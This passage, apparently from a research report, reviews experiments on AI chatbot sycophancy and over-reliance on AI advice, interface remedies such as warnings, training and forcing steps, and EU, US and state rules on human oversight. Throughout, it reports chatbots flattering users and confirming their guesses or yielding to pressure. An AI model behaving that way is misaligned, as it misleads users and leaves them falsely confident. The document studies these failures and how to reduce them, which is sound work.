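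They calculate that, averaged over many users, the probability given to each hypothesis does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth. Each individual, however, tends to become more certain of her own guess. If 30 people in 100 start out favouring the right hypothesis and 70 a wrong one, the split should be roughly the same after a long conversation, but everyone should be much more confident. The bot that always flatters in Chandra and colleagues' simulations has the same effect, with half of its users ending up certain of one view and half certain of the other.

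To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. An AI system, GPT-5.1, supplied the new sequences, following one of five sets of instructions.

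| How the AI chose or presented sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| With praise for the participant, no instruction on sequences | 11.8% | – |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

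Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used ordinary GPT-5.1. They also became much less confident, which was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of them still had the wrong rule at the end. Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect on people as the version told to confirm their guesses.

Batista and Griffiths did not plan the comparison between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 in advance, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. Even if a similar share of the random group were missing from the discovery figures and would all have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule. The planned comparison between confirming and contradicting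 sequences found no significant difference in discovery.

In the groups that saw confirming, contradicting or random sequences, every sequence fitted the true rule. The AI in the confirming group was much like Chandra and colleagues' factual bot: it made people more confident without telling them anything false about the rule. Praise does not seem to have been necessary, since people who received it found the rule at least as often as those using ordinary GPT-5.1. Random sequences were a better remedy than contradicting ones, since they are more likely to rule out several narrow guesses at once. If someone guesses "increases by 2", the sequence 2-8-14 refutes that guess, but she can switch to "even numbers that increase by equal steps" and still be wrong.

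The puzzle was abstract, the stakes were low, and a typical participant finished the study in about five minutes. People have stronger opinions about politics or their own health, which might make them harder to sway or might lead a chatbot to flatter them more. None of the groups received a warning, so the experiment doesn't test an informed user. A notice that the AI picks examples to fit the user's guess might well have stopped people from becoming more confident. But it would not have shown them a sequence that contradicted their guess, and most needed one to find the rule.

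## Interface designs that change how advice is used

The random sequences in the number puzzle helped people without any notice, and designers of AI tools have similar options. They can change when the advice appears, what the user has to do before seeing it, what comes with it, or the advice itself. The test for each change is again whether users reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. A design that makes people reject more of both can leave them less accurate, as in the earlier example with 100 cases.

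### A warning that people still notice

Browser security warnings can change behaviour on a large scale. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with a third of Firefox's. This gap suggests that design matters, though the two browsers may also attract different users. All of these warnings interrupt the user and concern the site she is about to visit, whereas a line of grey text under a chat box doesn't interrupt her or address the particular answer she is reading.

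Repetition weakens even a prominent warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in visual areas of the brain dropped sharply at the second viewing. Warnings whose appearance kept changing held attention better.

Doctors and nurses show a similar pattern at work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software gave them reminders about their patients' care. With each additional reminder in a visit, the clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats, as a notice under every AI answer would be.

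A hospital could instead show the warning only on the cases where it applies, such as scans from a machine that the AI handles badly. The outlier cues described earlier work the same way. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a similar experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which reading a short text about an AI's worse performance on unfamiliar data significantly reduced people's over-reliance on it. However, someone has to find out where the AI is weak before anyone can write the warning.

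Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how a general disclaimer affected the use of both good and bad advice. They gave 400 online participants two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer encouraging them to check it, another saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted, and a third received guidance that did not include the answer. A control group saw ordinary advice.

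These designs reduced over-reliance, but they generally also made people use less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. This may be because a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad argument but can't check an estimate of 856 jellybeans by looking harder at the photograph. The disclaimer may therefore help when people can check the advice. Participants saw the disclaimer on only a handful of questions, so the experiment can't show whether it would still work after a month of daily use.

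Telling people to distrust AI advice can do harm when they are less able to tell good advice from bad. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with an AI whose advice got worse during the task. Encouraging scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to lower it.

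### Short training

A short lesson can explain much more than a notice, and users need to read it only once. Puppart and Aru tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half read a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction. All then worked on eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and four of the eight recommendations were wrong. Students who rejected a recommendation chose from the remaining answers.

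| Share of recommendations accepted | General introduction | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong recommendations | 56% | 49% |
| Gap between them | 25 points | 14 points |

The text made students significantly more likely to reject correct recommendations. They also accepted fewer incorrect ones, but that drop could easily be due to chance. On these figures, the students who read the text became more suspicious of the recommendations and worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

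Even when students rejected a wrong recommendation, they usually didn't find the right answer. Across both groups, they found it after only 22 of 69 such rejections, which is not much better than guessing among the four remaining options. The literacy text gave students a reason to doubt ChatGPT but didn't help them with the maths. If the success rate after a rejection was the same in both groups, the text lowered students' scores by about 0.6 of a puzzle out of eight.

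The title of Puppart and Aru's paper is stronger than its evidence justifies. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. They cite a study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so a short text can work under some conditions.

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some had attended a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

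Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for the other pupils. The two groups did not reliably differ in how often they accepted good prompts (74% against 79%). After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

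This nearly passes the test, although it mostly concerns prompts rather than advice. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the later session. The pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot, which is another reason not to judge training by a questionnaire.

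Training can also teach people which questions not to ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Compared with a control group, people who saw either one were less willing to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk problems but just as willing to ask about lower-risk ones. General warnings tend not to produce this selective caution. However, the trial measured people's intentions, not their behavior.

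### Training people to resist sycophancy

People who know that a chatbot tends to agree with them can change what they type, an option that a radiologist given a fixed risk score doesn't have. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to teach this to 60 online participants with little chatbot experience. In each of four survival scenarios, two before the training and two after, participants ranked items by usefulness, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version.

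Everyone saw a video that introduced AI and mentioned sycophancy. One group then saw a video with general tips for writing prompts. The other group saw one that taught them to watch for agreement, leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, and ask for criticism and evidence.

People who began with worse rankings received worse advice from the chatbot, and the more of a person's mistakes it repeated, the worse their final ranking tended to be. The training against sycophancy did not reduce the share of mistakes the chatbot repeated or make the final rankings more accurate. It did make the chatbot much less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had (odds ratio of 0.26 relative to the other group).

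The training made the chatbot's copying less exact, but the errors still got through. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a chatbot may repeat a user's items simply because they are prominent in the conversation. If so, asking it to be critical addresses only part of the cause. The experiment also compared two kinds of training, and both groups had heard about sycophancy, so it can't show what awareness alone achieves.

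### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs prompt doctors to reconsider their first impressions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to choose a substitute for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

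The researchers compared three forcing steps with ordinary designs, which immediately showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with the AI's confidence level. Some participants had to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, some waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, and others saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing steps |
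|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps reduced the share of people who followed its suggestion from 64% to 48%, and recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by using it. But people's overall accuracy hardly changed. The last row, which is not in the paper, suggests a reason. The steps seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, and it was right three times as often as it was wrong. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from rounded averages. If it is correct, the same steps would make people less accurate overall with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

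When the advice was wrong, people also tended to do better with the designs they trusted and liked less. A company that chose its interface by customer ratings might therefore drop the one that best protects users from wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report that the steps mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the best ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The share who found the right ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts, 21 percentage points in the first group and 17 in the second.

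Later results are mixed. In a study of 373 participants, three forcing steps failed to reduce an AI's biasing influence on decisions about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, according to the literature review in *AI Watchdog* (2026). The failure was clearest among people who least enjoyed effortful thinking. A prediction about future violence is much harder to check than a claim about what is on a plate, so a person who stops to think may find nothing to object to.

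*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forcing steps on people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Over-reliance was lowest with a step about the plan's assumptions and highest with one using "what if" questions. Under-reliance did not differ significantly. The wording of a forcing step can therefore matter as much as its presence, and a designer who adds one without testing it might choose the wrong kind.

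Slowing people down does not necessarily make them better at telling right advice from wrong. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who took longer over wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over right recommendations rejected more of them. These are only correlations in a small sample, but they fit the pattern in the table above.

Making people care about accuracy is not enough either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that used a model that was usually wrong. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised their score with the model to 16%.

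Forcing steps also suit some tasks better than others. A pause before a diagnosis may be acceptable, but a pause before every autocompleted sentence would make the tool useless. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) makes this point and tests a less disruptive method, presenting the AI to writers as something that may have its own values. As the title indicates, this made people rely on it less. Lower reliance does not necessarily mean better writing, because a suggested sentence is rarely right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is.

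### Deciding before seeing the advice

Of the three steps that Buçinca and colleagues tested, deciding before seeing the AI's advice has the most support. It gives the user an estimate that the AI has not yet influenced, which the ideal correction needs. Doctors also deferred more when they saw a language model's recommendation before forming their own view. Deciding first also leaves a record of the unaided judgement, so a hospital can check whether its doctors are drifting towards the AI's errors. Still, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between deciding first, waiting and asking for the advice.

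The main drawback of having people decide before they see the AI's advice is that they may defend their first answer. Participants in the judge-adviser experiments all answered first, and they tended to give the advice too little weight. Deciding first could help a novice who would otherwise copy the AI, but hurt a specialist who already gives its advice too little weight. It also takes time on every case, including the large majority in which the doctor and the AI would have agreed. A hospital could save time by asking for a quick provisional reading, or by requiring one only for a random sample of cases.

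### Showing how sure the AI is

A measure of uncertainty for each case could identify the advice most likely to be wrong, which a general warning can't do. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and marks 30 of them as doubtful, including 15 of its 20 errors. A user who accepts the other 70 gets 65 right. If she decides the doubtful cases herself and is right 60% of the time, she gets another 18 right, for a total of 83. She does better than the AI alone because it is right in only half of the doubtful cases, so a user who also got only half of them right would gain nothing from the marks.

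Real displays have done less well. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Highlighting uncertain words had the smallest effect of the three designs that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested, and people liked it less than ordinary advice. They note that the highlighting marks the model's uncertainty about individual words, not about the meaning of its output. It may therefore mark a choice between two words for "large" but leave a false diagnosis unmarked.

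Uncertainty expressed in plain language may be easier to use. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people are less likely to rely on incorrect answers when the AI begins with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the wording. Such a phrase can improve decisions only if the AI uses it more often when its answer is wrong, because a phrase attached to every answer would be just another disclaimer.

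Links to sources have a more promising record than explanations or confidence scores. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that explanations raised people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. This is probably because an explanation comes from the same system as the answer, whereas a source gives the user something independent to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A source that takes twenty minutes to read might therefore not reduce over-reliance either.

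### A second opinion or an opposing argument

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, showed people a second opinion next to an AI's recommendation. When the opinion always appeared, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but also rejected more of its right ones, whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose to ask for a peer's opinion, those who did sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones. This may be because they asked when they already had some doubt about the recommendation.

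Showing users an argument against the AI's advice makes them consider why the advice might be wrong, but the argument also appears when the advice is right. In the number puzzle, random sequences seemed to help people more than contradicting ones did, so an independent second opinion may be more useful than one that always disagrees. Two AI systems that learned from similar data may share errors, however, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it appears.

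*AI Watchdog* is about using a second AI to watch for manipulation while the user talks to the first. It notes that nobody seems to have tested cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in long conversations. That gap matters for sycophancy because most forcing steps assume a single recommendation that the user accepts or rejects, while an hour-long conversation with a chatbot has no single moment for the user to stop and think.

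| Design | Tested on | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (Bo, Wan and Anderson) | Online participants | Less reliance | Net benefit on logic questions only |
| Literacy text (Puppart and Aru) | School students | No clear change | More rejection |
| Practical workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | School pupils | Fewer poor prompts accepted | No clear change for good prompts |
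| Forcing steps (Buçinca and colleagues) | Online participants | Less reliance | Probably a small loss of accuracy |
| Automatic second opinion (Lu and colleagues) | Online participants | Less reliance | More rejection |
| On-screen prompts to verify (Skitka and colleagues) | Professional pilots | No detectable change | Not reported |

The pilots are the only professionals in the table, and the design tested on them had no detectable effect. Explanations have also been tested on clinicians, including some who saw biased predictions, and had little effect. The promising results come mainly from students and online participants. Professionals could benefit more than these groups from a design that makes them reject wrong advice, because their own answers are more likely to be right. But they work under more time pressure and see the same screen thousands of times, so they could start clicking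 through a forcing step without thinking.

### Changing what the chatbot says

A designer can also improve the advice itself without trying to change the user's behavior. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) examined how a user's wording affects sycophancy. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). They wrote positive and negative versions of each, and attributed the beliefs and convictions either to the speaker or to "the user".

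Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) replied to the resulting 440 prompts, and two AI graders scored the replies from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored higher, and their scores rose as the user sounded more certain. The gap between questions and all other prompts was 24% of the scale.

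Some of that gap is almost built into the measure, because a reply can't agree too much with someone who hasn't taken a side. But the gap suggested a simple remedy, which is to rephrase the user's input as a question before answering it. Dubois and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with an instruction to answer "without being sycophantic".

| What happened to the user's statement | Reduction in sycophancy (units of the statistical model) |
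|---|---|
| The model answered it "without being sycophantic" | 0.62 |
| The same model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.97 |
| A separate model rewrote it and passed on only the question | 1.68 |

Using a separate model to rewrite the question probably worked best because the model that answered never received the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than the separate model, and also less than the plain instruction. The rewriting adds only a short delay, and the user can do it herself by typing "Was I right to leave early?" instead of "I was right to leave early."

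The effect on users of rewriting their prompts is unknown. Dubois and colleagues tested single replies to artificial prompts, with no human users, and chose questions that had no correct answer. Rewriting made the chatbots flatter less, but the study could not measure whether their advice became more accurate or led anyone to a better decision. Dubois and colleagues also warn that rewriting may change what the user meant and could remove reassurance where someone needs it.

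Other studies also found that telling a model not to flatter is unreliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models judge disputes in which the user is one party. The instruction "don't be sycophantic" had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and made GPT-4.1 side against the user, which is no better than unfairly favouring her. In *SWAY* (2026), a plain instruction worked least well when the user sounded most committed to a view, which is when she most needs an independent answer. The models did better when prompted to reason about what they would say if the user had assumed the opposite, though this led to some overcorrection.

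*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested models on 500 medical questions and found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. Models gave in to the user on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8 to 5.5% in other categories. Grounding the models, which generally means giving them reliable material to answer from, reduced sycophancy but did not remove the difference between categories. A hospital that tested a chatbot on a few easy topics could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

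### Chatbots that ask before they answer

A chatbot can also ask questions before it gives an opinion. If a user describes a quarrel with her sister, it might first ask what the sister said and how the argument began. The answers could include some of the sister's side, which sycophantic replies tend to leave out. The chatbot would still have only the user's account, but a fuller one.

Questions can also make the user examine an answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites research in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when asked questions designed to prompt their reasoning. In its own experiment, every participant received one response that followed the instructions and two that each broke one of them. Including both kinds is sensible, because if all the responses were faulty, general suspicion could look like better judgement.

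A question may lead the user. For example, "What did you do to make things better?" implies that the user did something, and a sycophantic chatbot could use her answer as further evidence that she was right. Extra questions also take time, and people in a hurry may give short answers or switch to a chatbot that answers without asking any.

### When resisting the user goes too far

Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that its diagnosis must be wrong because the patient's blood test came back normal. A sycophantic chatbot and a sensible one would both change their answer. A chatbot trained to stand firm when users disagree may ignore the blood test.

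Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured separately how four small open models responded to unsupported suggestions and to evidence. When a model had answered a question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence. When it had answered incorrectly, it received a note containing evidence for the right answer. An ideal model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

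Before any extra training, three of the models changed 50 to 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and the fourth, Qwen3, changed 17%. The four models corrected 54 to 64% of their wrong answers after reading the note, but only 40 to 56% when the same note appeared as the user's opinion.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers when users pushed back. Three models gave in less often on all four sets of questions, but in nine of those twelve cases they also became worse at using evidence on at least one measure. In the worst case, a version of Llama gave in 33 points less often on fact-checking questions but corrected its mistakes up to 54 points less often. The training made Qwen3, previously the firmest model, more likely to give in.

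The trade-off is common in these results but not inevitable. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same Llama model's rate of giving in fell by 42 points, and it also became about 10 points better at using evidence. Training models on both skills at once improved both in 10 of 16 cases, if a gain on either measure of updating counts as an improvement. These models were much smaller than the leading chatbots, so the size of the loss may be different in those chatbots.

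The trade-off seems to arise partly inside the models. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components were active when models gave in to pressure and when they responded to evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also reports a partial overlap. It found no consistent sign that sycophancy about facts shares a mechanism with excessive praise for users' work or approval of their moral views. Stopping a chatbot from giving in on facts may therefore do little to stop it from siding with a user who asks whether she was right to shout at her brother.

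Rewriting statements as questions might avoid some of this drawback, because it removes the user's conviction but can keep her evidence. "I'm sure it isn't an infection, the blood test was normal" could become "Is it an infection, given a normal blood test?" But a careless rewrite would also drop the blood test. Dubois and colleagues' prompts gave opinions without evidence, so their experiment could not detect such a loss. A fuller test would include users who have good reasons to disagree, and count how often the chatbot correctly changes its answer.

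## Laws that rely on notices and human overseers

Many rules require someone to warn, train or appoint the person who reads an AI system's output, rather than requiring the developer to change that output. Every such rule depends on an assumption about what that person will do next. The experiments on advice and warnings are relevant to most of these assumptions, although few tested the exact wording of a law.

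### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and migration, and AI built into products that already have to meet safety rules. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or employer, which uses it.

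| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Promote knowledge of AI among their staff |
| 13 | Providers | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups |
| 14 | Providers, partly through measures that deployers carry out | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
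| 26 | Deployers | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

The last three duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hiring tool must therefore comply from December 2027. A radiologist's scan-reading tool has until August 2028 if the Act treats it as part of a medical device.

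The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers remember that people may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

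A provider might try to meet this last requirement with a paragraph in the manual and a short online course. But people can be aware of automation bias and still show it. The pilots whom Skitka and colleagues trained to recognise it did no better than other pilots, and the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study followed planted errors even after a 20-hour course on language models. An overseer may also accept that the bias exists but believe it mainly affects other people.

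Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should require awareness of automation bias when it could regulate the risk directly. They note that it is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the drafting history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the Act gives the main duty to the wrong party. Providers must enable awareness, but deployers control many of the causes of the bias, such as workload and time pressure. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an authority would struggle to prove that an overseer was unaware of the bias or that the bias caused a particular decision. They propose that the technical standards that will specify the Act's requirements should refer to current research on automation bias.

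The first two paragraphs of Article 14 give regulators a stronger basis for action than the awareness clause. The first requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and the second requires that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An authority could argue that a provider who relied on a notice, despite evidence that such notices rarely change decisions, did not make effective oversight possible. It is unclear whether courts will accept this reading.

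For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If each would miss 30% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 9%. If the same features of the image or the system's score misled them both, they could still miss close to 30%. Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two pilots caught no more automation errors than pilots flying alone, but those crews worked together, whereas the Act requires separate checks. There is also a large exception, because EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

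Article 13 comes closest to requiring a directional warning. A provider that knew its model diagnosed pneumonia too often in patients over 80, as one model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did, would have good reason to say so in the instructions. But those instructions go to the hospital, and they help a doctor only if the hospital passes the warning on in a form she sees when she is treating an 85-year-old.

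Article 26 assumes that a competent person with authority will use it. Expertise helps, but the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Formal authority may not be enough either if a head of department asks for an explanation of every override but never of agreement.

As adopted, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, they must still promote adequate knowledge but no longer have to ensure a specific level. The experiments suggest that this weakening matters less than it might seem, because a literacy text made Puppart and Aru's students reject more good advice without clearly helping them reject bad advice. Clerc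 and colleagues' two-hour workshop, which consisted largely of practice, had better results, but an employer who wanted to comply cheaply would probably choose the text.

### Clinical decision support in the United States

American law regulates some medical software less strictly if doctors can check its recommendations. In 2016, Congress excluded clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not rely primarily on it. The FDA, the agency that regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026.

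The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the intended patients, the inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show facts about the patient that could affect the recommendation, such as missing or unexpected data. The agency does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review this information. For example, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may qualify for lighter regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains a device.

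The guidance discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, and gives urgency as a cause. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the FDA has moved its discussion of the bias to the fourth criterion and criticises the agency for citing only one source, from 2004. More references would have supported the point about time pressure. They would also have shown that automation bias occurs when people have time, as it did among Qazi and colleagues' doctors, who had 75 minutes for six cases.

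The central assumption is that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so and will find any errors. This is most plausible when checking is easy. One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure from published practice guidelines. A doctor can open the guideline and see whether it supports the suggestion. A plain-language account of how a company trained a statistical model gives her much less to check. Like the explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, it may not protect her from a biased model.

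The recommendation about missing and unexpected data has better support. A notice about such data resembles the outlier cues that helped people adjust an AI's forecasts, because it appears when there is a specific reason for doubt. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Such software may make automation bias more likely, because it doesn't remind doctors of alternatives as a list of options would.

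The exclusion for urgent decisions depends on the task, not the doctor's workload. A specialist with forty patients waiting may have no more time to review a non-urgent recommendation than a colleague in an emergency department. The specialists in Tao and colleagues' trial spent an average of 15 seconds on the chatbot's report. The FDA mentions that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion. Testing under a realistic workload with some wrong recommendations would address the problem directly, but the guidance does not require it.

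The radiologist's scan reader is not exempt, because software that analyses medical images is a device regardless of what she can review. The same is true of software that gives recommendations to patients or carers, so the FDA does not accept a human check as a substitute for regulating either kind of product.

### Written cautions for judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the method as a trade secret. Eric Loomis argued that this denied him due process because he could not check how the program calculated his scores. The court ruled against him but set conditions on using the scores (California Courts, 2024).

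A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report to the judge that includes COMPAS scores must contain written cautions, which tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how the program weighs different factors;
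- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe developed the program for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

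The court expected these cautions to help judges "better assess the weight" that the scores deserve. Most of them give judges a reason to doubt the scores without indicating whether the scores are too high or too low. Like other vague warnings, they can therefore help only a judge who trusts the scores too much.

The caution about minority offenders does suggest the direction of the bias. The opinion describes an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Florida, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as higher-risk, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk. Northpointe disputes this. But even a judge who knew the exact size of the bias could not subtract points from black defendants' scores and add them to white defendants' scores, because she would be basing sentences on race. She can lawfully use the caution only as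 a reason to trust the scores less in general. Removing the bias would require changing the program.

Loomis's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a score has influenced a judge. The trial judge had been told some of the limits on using the scores but not the cautions. At sentencing, the judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history and the risk tools "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which had only reinforced the other factors. The Supreme Court accepted this, and it may well be true. But people are poor at detecting influences on their own judgement, and a score that reinforces a judge's other reasons could change the outcome of a closer case.

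Requiring judges to give independent reasons may not reveal much either. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, so a judge who simply followed the score could usually cite that history as a separate reason for the sentence.

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expects staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases, and encourages them to use their judgement. That rate limits how many errors they can correct. If a tool was wrong in 30% of cases, staff who overrode it in 10% could correct at most a third of its errors.

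### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Rules for chatbots began with a simpler notice, which New York has required since 5 November 2025, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. Operators of AI companions, programs that simulate a friend or romantic partner, must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a session and every three hours after that. Operators must also detect signs that a user is suicidal and refer the person to a crisis service.

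California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, similarly requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors of this every three hours and suggest that they take a break.

In WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York assemblyman Alex Bores explained why users should be reminded that they are talking to an AI. He accepted that people usually know this, but said they start to treat the AI like a person anyway and that a reminder interrupts this. His argument avoids the objection that the notice gives people no new information.

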